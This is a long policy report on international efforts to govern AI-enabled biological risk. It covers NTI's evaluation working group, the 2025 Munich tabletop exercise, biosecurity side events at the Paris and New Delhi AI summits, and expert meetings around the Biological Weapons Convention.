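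The group will also examine which abilities matter for biological risk. NTI argues that none of the three kinds of study measures risk directly. To infer risk from a score, an evaluator must also specify who the attacker is, where they would use the model and what stands in their way. A higher score on factual questions may change little if the attacker's main obstacle is getting materials or learning laboratory skills. Evidence that a model can solve practical problems may be more worrying, because the model could get someone past a step they would otherwise fail. The group will separate help for beginners from help for people who are already capable. This distinction is especially useful given Hersman and Nelson's complaint that companies focus too much on lone individuals.

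A third line of work deals with the quality of the tests. Participants will check whether tasks measure what they are supposed to, whether scores stay stable across repeated runs and different graders, and whether the questions appeared in the models' training data. They will also study how well capability scores predict the results of uplift studies. The two 2026 trials suggest that the relationship may be weak for laboratory work, but two trials are far too few to establish this.

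The last line of work concerns what else a developer or government would need to know before using a test result to restrict or release a model.

NTI expects four initial products, including a research agenda, a taxonomy of evaluations and a shared reporting template. The agenda may also identify organisations well placed to lead particular studies. The taxonomy will sort evaluations by their purpose and by what they test, building on existing work such as the Frontier Model Forum's classification of AI-bio safety evaluations by method and domain. STREAM already offers a reporting template for chemical and biological tests, so the new one will be worth having mainly if evaluators in China and the West both use it.

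The fourth product is an interpretation exercise in which participants will take the same finding, real or hypothetical, and decide what they would do about safeguards, deployment and release. The organisers then want to find out why the answers differ. Participants may read the evidence differently, assume different attackers or ways of releasing the model, or have different thresholds for action.

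If evaluators find that a model gives beginners useful help with failed experiments, a company that hosts the model can tighten its filter. A company that has published the weights can neither do that nor recall the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argued that developers of open-weight models should therefore set more cautious triggers for capability testing before release. Concordia AI wrote that framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI, separately from the working group. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, while the best-known American ones mostly do not, so an apparent disagreement between Chinese and American evaluators about danger could instead reflect a difference in how their countries' companies release models.

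This exercise may be the most useful of the four products because it could show governments which disagreements better testing would resolve.

### The price of talking across borders

Participants may discuss only lawfully public information, and they must keep any analysis of methods general. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, weaknesses of particular models, biological protocols or advice on troubleshooting experiments. The group will not ask for unpublished test questions, evaluation data, code or model weights, and it will not test or certify individual models.

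These limits make it easier for employees of competing companies in rival countries to attend. NTI does not mention export controls, but its ban on exchanging "technical data or technology" uses export-control terms. US export rules generally exempt published information, so an American evaluator who follows the group's rules probably runs much less legal risk in talking to a Chinese colleague. The group's rules also limit information hazards.

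However, they limit what the group can check. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quoted OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI based the test on 21 private experimental results from seven academics. The working group can discuss that description but cannot examine the questions or repeat the test.

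Evaluators have good reasons to keep questions private. Publishing them is a security risk, and a model may learn them during training and then score well without having the underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that the publicly described biological benchmarks had all quickly become too easy. A group that can examine only public material may therefore spend much of its time on tests that developers no longer find informative.

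Still, an institute can publish much of what makes scores hard to compare, including reasoning effort, tools, marking scheme and treatment of refusals, without revealing its questions. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute similarly holds that evaluators should state their purpose and methods clearly while withholding sensitive chemical and biological datasets. A template covering only these test conditions and scoring rules would account for every difference in the invented example above.

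Secrecy about who is involved is harder to justify on safety grounds. NTI invites participants after a short call about their work, the group does not publish its membership, and its meetings follow the Chatham House Rule. Outsiders cannot tell whether any leading AI developer takes part, or whether the Chinese participants include anyone whose tests influence government policy. They also cannot tell whether companies that would have to fill in the reporting template helped decide how much information it requires.

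When SecureBio assesses a model, it discloses its funding, which versions of the model it could test and any access it considered insufficient. NTI's terms for the working group do not require participants to publish comparable information about themselves. Outsiders will have to judge the group mostly by its publications. As of mid-November 2026, about three months after the launch, NTI had not listed any.

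## What did the exercise and meetings at the Munich Security Conference find?

The Forum and its evaluation group mostly involve specialists, so NTI also works through the Munich Security Conference (MSC), an annual conference on international security, to reach senior political and security figures. The two organisations jointly ran a tabletop exercise on biological threats each year from 2019 to 2022, and NTI's *Report Launch* (2025) describes a fifth, about the misuse of AI. It took place on 13 February 2025 as an official side event of the conference, as NTI (2025) had announced.

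According to Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, the organisers wanted participants to explore the benefits and dangers of AI in biology and discuss ways to prevent misuse. The fourteen participants came from fields including biotechnology, public health and counterterrorism, but none worked for a frontier AI developer. The co-chairs were Ernest Moniz, then head of NTI, and Wolfgang Ischinger of the MSC's foundation.

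### An invented pandemic in three moves

The story begins with an unusual outbreak in the fictional country of Ankovia. Investigators later find that a well-funded extremist group, whose members include trained scientists, made the virus with help from AI tools and released it deliberately. The organisers told the story in three stages, or "moves", with a discussion after each.

| Move | Date in the story | Total cases | Total deaths | Main subject of discussion |
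|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | Biological design tools and their lack of safeguards |
| 2 | 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | Risks and benefits particular to these tools |
| 3 | 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Ways to prevent another attack |

In the last move, participants became members of an international commission of inquiry and had to judge a list of possible policies.

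These figures come from a model that specialists at Deloitte built for the exercise. They depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast. The model assumes that nobody is immune, that each infected person at first infects 2.4 others, that public restrictions cut that number by 40 per cent after a month, and that no vaccine arrives until day 400. After the cut, each case still causes about 1.4 new ones, so the outbreak keeps growing. If the restrictions had cut transmission by two thirds, each case would have caused fewer than one new case, and the outbreak would have shrunk.

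The death toll is just as sensitive to the assumptions. In the model, a tenth of infected people need a ventilator, and the world has about 658,000 ventilators. If there were enough for every patient who reached hospital, the same number of cases would lead to about 12 million deaths instead of 60 million, with the other assumptions unchanged.

Some people have mistaken an earlier scenario in this series for a prediction or a plan. In the fictional 2021 scenario, an engineered strain of monkeypox began spreading in May 2022 and killed about 270 million people. When real monkeypox cases appeared in several countries in 2022, social media users circulated NTI's report alongside false claims about it. NTI replied that the timing was a coincidence and that it had picked the virus from a list its expert advisers supplied. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned*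 also found that the exercise was not evidence of a deliberate outbreak.

NTI (2022) put the death toll in the fourth scenario at more than 120 million. The fictional tolls fell from 270 million in 2021 to 60 million in 2025 because NTI chose different scenarios, not because the danger declined.

### How participants judged the threat

The participants found the scenario plausible, although several described it as an event that worries security professionals despite its assumed low probability. They compared the scenario's fictional group with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al Qaeda, both of which tried to develop biological weapons. Those efforts failed mainly because the groups lacked scientific expertise or the authorities stopped them in time. Participants thought AI could make lack of expertise less of an obstacle.

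They disagreed about how much difference this would make. Some argued that an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, which AI cannot easily supply. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave this view some support, because very few novices completed the work with or without a language model. But the extremists in the scenario were trained scientists, so a trial with novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help them. The scenario avoided the narrow focus on lone individuals that Hersman and Nelson criticised.

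Participants also disagreed about how much AI would help states. One thought governments had little need for AI because they can already hire experts. Others replied that AI could still make a state's weapons more effective, and that outsiders could do little about it except try to influence the state's intentions. Another suggested that AI might help small groups more with attack and governments more with defence, for example through earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine development.

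No participant favored a wait-and-see approach, but participants warned that hasty or very broad rules could obstruct useful research and create a false sense of security. They preferred to concentrate on a few critical steps, above all the point where someone turns a digital design into physical material. Authorities could also watch for suspicious purchases and payments, and one participant thought they could learn from how financial regulators track cryptocurrency.

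The group wanted the developers of biological AI tools to take the lead on safeguards, because they understand the tools much better than regulators do. Their model was the DNA synthesis industry, whose companies set up voluntary screening standards through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Two of the 14 participants worked for Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, which may partly explain the favourable view of that industry. The comparison is also imperfect, because DNA suppliers are companies that can be sued if an attacker uses their products, whereas many design tools come from academic groups. Participants recognised that the academic tradition of open publication could hinder safeguards, and worried that AI might advance faster than scientists could agree on norms.

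### Six policy options

The commission of inquiry considered six ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools. For each one, participants discussed how well it would work, whether it was feasible and how much it would hold back science.

| Option | What it would involve | Participants' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Users must meet set criteria, with stricter checks for riskier tools | The most promising option: moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done properly |
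| Incentives | Grants, tax breaks or faster approval for those who follow good practice | Supported, especially at national level |
| Built-in screening | The tool checks its own designs and refuses or flags dangerous ones | Medium to high effectiveness and medium feasibility, but immature technology |
| Codes of conduct | Scientists agree voluntary standards | Easy to introduce, but of doubtful use against determined attackers |
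| Punitive measures | Prosecution, sanctions or export controls | Sharp disagreement |
| Controls on training data | Limits on access to sensitive biological data | Low feasibility and disputed effectiveness; most participants wanted to reject it or explore it only in narrow cases |

Severance and colleagues describe these judgements in words and give no vote counts, so the order is approximate. The order also applies only to biological design tools, not to general-purpose models.

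Managed access appealed to participants partly because it might satisfy scientists who favour open publication. Open tools are easy to obtain, check and maintain, and a well-run access system could offer similar benefits. Participants also said that researchers from every region should be able to qualify for access and that scientists should help design the rules.

However, they were judging a general idea, and the full framework that Carter and Butchello published in January 2026 left difficult details unsettled. The extremists in the scenario had posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy their supplies, and a similar deception might also get a group past a tool developer's checks.

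Incentives would work best on people who want to comply. Several participants thought funding agencies could make biosecurity a condition of their grants, which would give universities a strong reason to cooperate but would not affect a group with its own money. Participants had a similar doubt about codes of conduct, and several warned that these could become "security theater", visible activity that does little about the underlying danger. One participant said current screening tools "aren't very good".

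The argument over punishment was mainly about enforcement. Some participants believed penalties would deter attackers, while others doubted that countries could ever agree on how to impose them. A few thought penalties might work only within individual countries, where governments already have the authority to enforce them.

The low rating for data controls needs the most careful interpretation, because participants rejected a broader policy than the one on the list. They objected that public databases already hold vast amounts of biological data, but the organisers had defined the option as covering data that is not yet public or that scientists have not yet produced. Severance and colleagues report little discussion of either kind. The rating is therefore weak evidence against Yassif's proposal to set conditions on new data from the start.

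### An official forum, but no new regime

Participants also wanted an international forum on AI and biology. They thought the BWC and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, were poorly suited to such a fast-moving field. A forum could analyse particular threats, forecast the most worrying scenarios and discuss "red lines", meaning levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate action.

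Yet the same participants did not want to create a new formal regime or overload existing bodies that lack the expertise. These views can be compatible if governments meet regularly without negotiating a treaty. NAAIMES, the network of government AI testing bodies, already works roughly like this.

Severance and colleagues call for an "official forum" in the title of this finding, but in their account of the discussion they mention only a "dedicated international forum" and a "platform". It is therefore unclear how many participants wanted governments to run it.

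The report's four recommendations come from its authors, who state that participants do not necessarily share them:

- Governments, industry and philanthropic organisations should pay for research on safeguards.
- National governments should set up AI safety and security institutes whose work includes biology.
- International partners should use a global platform to develop and spread good practice.
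- Scientists and security agencies should use AI to detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and find people who are trying to make weapons.

The second recommendation has no direct counterpart in the published findings, which do not mention AI safety institutes. The fourth recommendation follows closely from the participants' insistence on preserving the benefits of AI.

Under the third, the authors call for greater international support for the AIxBio Global Forum. The Forum is an NTI project, and three of the four authors work for NTI, Hayley Severance and Jaime Yassif as staff and Nikki Teran as a consultant. Their case is reasonable, since the Forum already exists and brings together the kinds of people the participants had in mind, but it is unofficial. The authors also want national AI institutes to join such platforms, which would strengthen the Forum's links to governments without making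 it an official body.

### What such an exercise can show

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) cites a review by Bartels that identified four kinds of policy game. One kind, the "system exploration" game, draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. The 2025 exercise fits this description well. It is useful evidence about which weaknesses worry experienced people and where they disagree, but it provides no evidence of how likely an attack is and did not test whether any of the six policies would stop one.

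The choice of scenario also influences participants' answers. NTI asked them to discuss safeguards for design tools after presenting a pandemic scenario in which attackers had used unprotected design tools. If the attackers had instead stolen a natural virus from a laboratory, the same people might have put laboratory security first. Severance and colleagues report no survey of participants' opinions before the exercise, so they cannot show whether the scenario changed anyone's mind.

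Researchers know more about the exercises health agencies use to rehearse for emergencies, but that evidence is thin too. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) notes that such exercises can improve participants' knowledge and confidence and expose gaps in an organisation's plans. Few studies have examined whether the exercises improve performance in a real emergency. Of the 15 studies in the review, only six reported enough detail to meet more than half of the quality criteria. The Munich participants were not rehearsing any organisation's plan, so even the better-supported benefits may not apply to them.

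Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* reported that earlier pandemic exercises had anticipated leaky travel bans, a scramble for vaccines and disputes between American state and federal leaders. None anticipated the level of political dysfunction in the United States during COVID-19. Exercises may be better at identifying practical problems than at predicting how leaders will behave.

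Role-playing can reveal more about conflicts of interest. In February 2024, the research group FP Analytics, CEPI and the MSC held a separate simulation of an AI-engineered virus in Munich. According to FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024), 24 senior figures played governments, international bodies and industry groups in pairs. Those representing countries and institutions in the Global South first tried to secure vaccines and protective equipment. The pair playing the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention later complained that Africa had developed neither the virus it was suffering from nor the technology used to make it. The pair playing an AI industry coalition argued that technology companies should regulate themselves and that punitive rules could stifle life-saving innovation.

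At NTI's exercise a year later, everyone in the final move sat on the same commission, which probably made it easier to agree but hid disputes of this kind. Even so, participants at both events wanted stronger checks when customers order DNA and found the BWC inadequate.

The technical assessment has held up less well. FP Analytics wrote in April 2024 that chatbots generally did not give attackers information unavailable elsewhere. Models have become much more capable since then, as Anthropic's CB-1 verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows.

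### The 2026 roundtable on the Biological Weapons Convention

In February 2026, NTI returned to the weaknesses of the BWC at a Munich roundtable on modernising the treaty. NTI (2026) reported that participants thought new technologies were straining confidence that states are complying. They identified the need for consensus and the treaty's limited institutional support as obstacles to reform. They discussed proposals to use AI for verification, called for stronger transparency measures and wanted the convention to include private industry more.

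The call to involve industry addresses the gap that led to these forums, but NTI did not explain how companies would take part. They cannot join the treaty, so they might give evidence at meetings or provide experts for the planned science and technology mechanism. Either would give diplomats better information, but would not bind companies to do anything.

AI-enabled verification was equally undefined. In the 2025 report, Severance and colleagues had suggested that intelligence agencies use AI to search trade, financial and communications data for signs of a weapons programme. BWC members could try something similar, but vaccine manufacturers also make many of the purchases that would raise suspicion. Any system within the treaty would also need the consent of every state taking part in the decision, including any that was hiding a weapons programme.

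The group tried to develop a strategic vision for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. NTI's account is one paragraph long, names no participants and does not describe that vision. It is good evidence of the topics the group discussed but weak evidence of how far they agreed.

On 15 February 2025, CEPI, Brown University's Pandemic Center and NTI brought rising biosecurity leaders from the Global South together with senior decision-makers in Munich. NTI (2025) reported that the rising leaders signed a declaration asking for dedicated sessions for emerging leaders at future conferences and for biosecurity to become a core part of global health funding. They also wanted developers of new technologies to build in protective measures from the start.

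### The launch of IBBIS

NTI had also used the 2024 conference to launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), later one of the models for the Forum. NTI introduced IBBIS on 15 February as an independent body based in Geneva. Its first executive director was Piers Millett, and its advisory group had 13 members from 12 countries, including China, India, Pakistan and Zambia. Devex's *New firm to fight biosecurity threats* reported IBBIS's claim to be the first international organisation of its kind dedicated to strengthening biosecurity governance.

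NTI's (2024) advance list of speakers for the launch included the chief scientist of the World Health Organization and a biosafety specialist from Tianjin University. NTI also planned a roundtable on AI and the life sciences for the following day, with Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security policy, among the speakers. Frontier developers were therefore on the Munich programme in 2024, but none took part in the 2025 exercise.

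IBBIS started with the Common Mechanism, a working program that helps DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. A shared tool is useful because many suppliers cannot afford to develop their own, and an attacker turned away by a careful company can try a less careful one. But screening is voluntary in most places, so the tool alone cannot stop attackers from finding a supplier that does not screen. Participants in the 2025 exercise also raised the concern that attackers could use AI to get dangerous orders past the screening software.

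The launch also shows that NTI can turn a project into a separate organisation. NTI raised money from philanthropic donors for IBBIS's initial costs and gave the organisation its own director, whereas the Forum was still an NTI project in August 2026. The funding was meant to let IBBIS expand beyond DNA screening within three years, or by early 2027, and future work could include helping funders and publishers manage the risks of dual-use research. IBBIS has since started a project on international screening standards, and the project's head spoke at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to IBBIS (2025).

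## What came of the biosecurity meetings held beside the AI summits?

NTI and RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, held a workshop on AI and biology in Paris on 11 February 2025, two days before the Munich exercise. It was an official side event of the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. About 25 experts from governments, companies and research institutions took part, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. They filled in questionnaires beforehand and met in three sessions.

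Each session matched one of NTI's three stated aims for the meeting: a shared way to decide when AI poses an unacceptable biological risk, a research agenda for technical safeguards, and closer cooperation among AI safety institutes.

### Thresholds and "if–then" rules

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including the risk that a model could meaningfully help someone outside government obtain chemical or biological weapons. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. The countries were to bring proposals to the summit in France, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks*. The Paris workshop therefore worked on a task that ministers had set for the summit itself.

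*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the workshop wanted to move from broad scenarios to specific, measurable signs of danger. They favoured "if–then" rules, which tie a measurable trigger to a response agreed in advance.

Suppose several institutes share a test of how well a model can explain why laboratory experiments fail, and specialists average 50 per cent on it. (The figures are invented.) The institutes might agree that if a model scores above 50 per cent with its safeguards off, its developer will offer those abilities only to verified users. They could also require the developer to have its user checks ready once a model reaches 45 per cent, because the next model might score above 50.

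Applying such a rule doesn't require estimating the probability of an attack, which is useful because nobody has a reliable estimate. RAND describes the proposed frameworks as "modular", so institutes could presumably replace a test that had become too easy without revising every other rule. A new dataset could also serve as the trigger instead of a test score. Biological models depend on large, high-quality datasets, so the release of an important one could prompt a fresh assessment before anyone has trained a model on it.

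But a rule like this depends on different institutes getting comparable test results. In the earlier invented example, two institutes scored the same model at 84 and 40 per cent, which would put it over the limit in one country and below both triggers in the other. Someone also has to choose the numbers, and a limit set at the level of an average specialist might be too low if the attackers lack equipment, or too high if they are already skilled and need help with only one step.

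Companies have used the same logic for some time. In Seoul, leading developers signed voluntary commitments to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below those levels. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noted in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they promised. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are risk thresholds of this kind, but they belong to one company.

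The Paris participants wanted technical experts from different organisations to agree on the limits, and they recognised that policymakers would then have to back those limits. The workshop produced support for a method, but neither NTI nor RAND reported agreement on any particular numerical limit.

### A research agenda and closer cooperation

NTI had been working on a research agenda since 2024. In Paris, the experts from safety institutes agreed that a comprehensive agenda would be valuable and thought people outside government could help them write it. NTI's web page for the AIxBio Global Forum now describes an "evolving research agenda", but NTI does not credit any particular part of it to the Paris discussion.

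Among the research priorities participants suggested were safe "proxy" environments, in which testers can study how an AI system might contribute to misuse without handling anything dangerous. Proxies also make tests easier to share, but testers have to show that success on the proxy predicts success on the real task. Participants also wanted to test general-purpose and specialised tools against scenarios involving attacks on health care or public infrastructure.

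NTI reported two main ideas for cooperation: the institutes could expand their international network, and they could take part in the AIxBio Global Forum. The network, since renamed NAAIMES, was the same size in 2026 as when it started in November 2024.

RAND also lists eight broader actions that participants proposed, including "coalitions of the willing", contact points at the World Health Organization and UN bodies, international safety standards, and clearer communication about risk. A few willing governments could adopt an if–then rule within months, but a standard that most countries accept could take years. RAND's summary doesn't rank the eight actions or name an organisation to lead them.

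A separate side event in Paris dealt with AI in the life sciences, with a panel that included IBBIS, the European Commission's AI Office and the Frontier Model Forum. These organisations deal with different stages at which someone could stop an attack, from when a model answers a question to when someone orders DNA. Much less is public about this discussion than about the workshop, and there is no sign that the panel made a joint proposal.

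### Why the Paris statement left biology out

The official outcome of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), does not mention biology, weapons or risk thresholds. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there, but the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the integrity of information. Their priorities were access to AI, open and ethical development, competition, jobs and energy use.

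The workshop came too late to change the summit's final statement. Transformer's *Leaked* had revealed a draft dated 30 January that barely mentioned AI risks. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries signed the final version on 11 February, the day of the workshop. China signed, but the United States and the UK did not. RAND published the workshop proceedings on 24 September, more than seven months later. The workshop could have influenced a summit text only at the next summit, in New Delhi.

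### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first country in the Global South to host one of these summits, and it chose "impact" as the theme. IAPS describes panels on spreading the use of AI in finance, health care and agriculture. Biosecurity was on the programme, mostly in side events.

Before the summit, Butchello asked governments and science funders, on NTI's behalf, to reward developers who build safeguards into biological tools. He also called for national rules that concentrate on the riskiest capabilities. He cited the International Bio Funders Compact, whose members commit to making biosafety and biosecurity part of their funding, as a model for the first request. The Compact requires funded projects to include safeguards and helps pay for them, which matters for institutions that could not otherwise afford them. He pointed to the EU's AI Act, which applies stricter rules to riskier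 uses, as a model for the second. Butchello argued that India could design such rules from the start, while many richer countries have had to add safeguards later.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and INHR, a Geneva organisation that also runs an unofficial dialogue with its own recommendations on AIxBio, scheduled a two-hour panel on AI safety and biosecurity in Asia for 18 February. It was part of the official programme but closed to the public. AI Safety Asia (AISA) provided the registration form, *AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia*, as well as the moderator and one of the six advertised speakers. The other speakers included a retired Indian general, an adviser from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and a former US assistant secretary of defence who advises the AI company Cognition. None was listed as working for a company that builds the most capable models.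 The hosts do not appear to have published an account of the discussion, so the panel is evidence of interest in the subject but not of any agreement.

The best-documented New Delhi event is a public session on safeguards for scientific AI, held on 20 February. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) summarises and transcribes it. One speaker, a biosecurity specialist who had worked in disarmament, said that governments used to control biological risk mainly by inspecting laboratories and regulating the transfer of samples. The speaker thought there were probably more than 1,500 AI design tools, which let scientists do more of the risky work on a computer before any of these checks apply.

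Like some of the Munich participants, the same speaker later pointed out that an attacker still needs physical equipment, so the older checks still matter.

The specialist also doubted that one authority in Delhi could oversee all of India's research, because its scientific institutions vary so much. The proposed alternative was to train laboratories' existing biosafety and information-security officers and add questions about AI to existing grant reviews. This approach fits well with NTI's emphasis on funders but, like the incentives discussed in Munich, would do little about a group outside recognised institutions.

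Another speaker, whom the moderator called "P.T." (probably P. T. Nhean, AISA's biosecurity director), spoke about open science and favoured assessing tools before release, since a developer can rarely withdraw a dangerous tool afterwards. Verified researchers could then get fuller access for defensive work such as developing vaccines. The speaker warned against treating open-source software as dangerous in itself, because poorly funded laboratories depend on it. This position is close to NTI's managed access framework, but with more emphasis on the harm restrictions would do to scientists in poorer countries.

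The speaker also wanted an independent institute with formal links to governments to review the risks every six months and share the results with approved experts at different levels of confidentiality. Regular reviews would be better than occasional inspections, but the field can change a lot in six months, as NTI found with its spring 2026 horizon scan.

A third panellist said that language models trained mostly on Western data fail 20 to 30 per cent of the biological safety benchmarks relevant to Southeast Asia, according to Digital Watch. If that figure is right, a model that passes tests written in London or Washington may still be unsafe elsewhere. The panel also discussed disease surveillance in Southeast Asia, where countries store health data in different formats and under different laws. One proposal was to agree legal protections for emergency data sharing before the next outbreak.

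The Paris workshop focused on how to judge the most advanced models, and its participants came from advanced industrial economies. In New Delhi the speakers were more concerned with whether ordinary institutions had the staff, money and data to use AI safely. These problems require separate measures, such as if–then rules for what a company in California releases and better training for biosafety officers in India.

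### What reached the official texts

The governments at New Delhi also left biological risk out of their declaration.

| Summit | Host | Main concerns | Biological risk in the governments' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UK | Safety of the most advanced models | Biotechnology named as an area of special concern |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Help with chemical or biological weapons named as a severe risk |
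| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Access, open and ethical AI, competition, jobs and energy | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Economic and social benefits, wider access to AI | None |

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) supports "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. That wording is so general that it fits both of NTI's requests and almost any other policy on AI safety. The declaration does not mention funders' incentives for biosecurity, biological design tools or if–then thresholds. The official texts of the two summits therefore contain no specific proposal from the Paris workshop or the New Delhi side events.

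IAPS notes that the New Delhi declaration omits frontier AI altogether, so biology was not singled out for exclusion. It also notes that the companies' new commitments at the summit dealt with sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. The US delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, which probably made it easier to endorse. The final list of endorsers has 87 countries, including the United States, the UK and China.

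The Trusted AI Commons, an initiative in the declaration, could still be useful. It is a voluntary collection of tools, tests and good practices that anyone can use, and biosecurity groups could contribute reporting templates or general guidance to it.

At the earlier Bletchley and Seoul summits, by contrast, governments put biological risk in their texts, but there is little public information about separate biosecurity meetings beside either one. The Seoul agreement shows that governments can reach a common position on the subject without a side event like the one in Paris. But no permanent body existed to continue the promised work on thresholds from one summit to the next, so a later host could easily let the subject drop.

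### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the earlier "Road to Geneva" meetings will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Biosecurity groups will therefore be able to make proposals before diplomats have settled the text, a chance the Paris workshop did not have.

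Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026) records that the consultation's organisers held a private roundtable on 1 April 2026 and received 55 written submissions. They sent the results to the Swiss government that month. The business and technology association digitalswitzerland is planning a large side event on trustworthy AI, but there appear to be no public plans yet for one on biosecurity.

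## What have side events at Biological Weapons Convention meetings achieved?

Since about the end of 2023, NTI, the US government, UN bodies and others have briefed diplomats on AI and biology at regular side events during BWC meetings in Geneva. Over the same period, the diplomats have been negotiating a permanent science and technology mechanism, which would give member states expert advice between their five-yearly review conferences. Any influence the side events have had on the convention is most likely to appear in the text on this mechanism.

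### How a side event works

Most side events take place over lunch. The Working Group's formal sessions run from 10:00 to 13:00 and from 15:00 to 18:00, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Organisers usually take a room in the same complex, the Palais des Nations, from 13:15 to 14:45. Governments, UN bodies, science academies, university institutes and non-profits have all hosted events. The BWC's Implementation Support Unit posts the details on each session's official web page.

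The potential audience for side events includes national delegates, observers such as the EU and the World Health Organization, and registered outsiders. Thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended the annual meeting of member states in December 2025, according to its official report (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025).

Nothing said at a side event enters the official record by itself. At the end of a session, delegates adopt a report that covers the formal proceedings and lists the documents submitted to them. An idea from a side event gets into the process only if a delegation puts it in a working paper or proposes it as wording for the draft, and any government can still block it. In December 2025 the Working Group's chair, Ambassador Meyer, also began rejecting any amendment that only one delegation supported, as Guthrie recorded in CBW Events' *The Sixth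 Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

### A trial run in Trieste

NTI's first side event on AI and the life sciences probably took place in December 2023. NTI's web page for it, *BWC Side Event*, lists a room and a time but no date. The time is in Central European Time, which Switzerland uses only in winter, and the Working Group met in December of both 2023 and 2024. The earlier meeting is more likely because the presentations covered a "recent" NTI report, published in 2023, with the same title as the event. The page names no speakers, so it is unclear whether anyone from an AI developer took part.

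A much more ambitious effort followed on 27 and 28 February 2024, when scientists met in Trieste, Italy, and acted as the scientific advisory body that the BWC lacks, with AI as their test subject. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, organised the exercise with the US National Academies. IAP's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the exercise. IAP invited 38 participants from 32 countries, covering all five of the UN's regional groups, and 20 online observers.

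BWC members were already considering a "hybrid" design for such a body. A large group open to experts from every member state would gather information on a subject, and a small committee would then study it more closely. IAP tested both parts. It held an online meeting in the large, open format on 14 November 2023 to narrow the questions, and the Trieste participants then acted as the small committee. Both meetings were invitation-only and held under the Chatham House Rule.

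The Trieste meeting began with three briefings. Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg discussed what AI might mean for the convention, and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described how South Africa uses AI to monitor pests and manage disease. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham presented the findings of NTI's 2023 report, which she had co-written. Participants then split into two groups, and both groups answered questions about how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help or harm security. People from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland, Iran, Argentina and the United States helped run the meeting and write it up. At the end, everyone reviewed a draft report and accepted it as an accurate record, but they did not try to agree on recommendations.

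Participants thought AI-assisted protein design already mattered for the convention, because tools that help scientists design medicines might also help someone design toxins. They suggested that a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists study the issue. They also wanted a primer on AI for diplomats, and thought a future advisory body could make AI a standing agenda item.

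They were cautious about the size of the danger and, like some participants in the later Munich exercise, stressed that an attacker would still need equipment and practical skill. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some of the discussion was about how AI might distract governments from familiar pathogens, which may offer attackers an easier route than anything new.

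The report contains two conclusions about international cooperation that seem to conflict. Participants thought AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share and analyse, but could also widen that gap. IAP explains that the optimistic discussion considered only access to the tools, not the money and expertise needed to run them. The pessimistic conclusion is therefore better supported, at least for countries that lack both.

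Some of the report's technical findings soon went out of date. According to the report, protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses, but within about two years researchers had used Evo to design working viruses. This supports the participants' call for continuous review.

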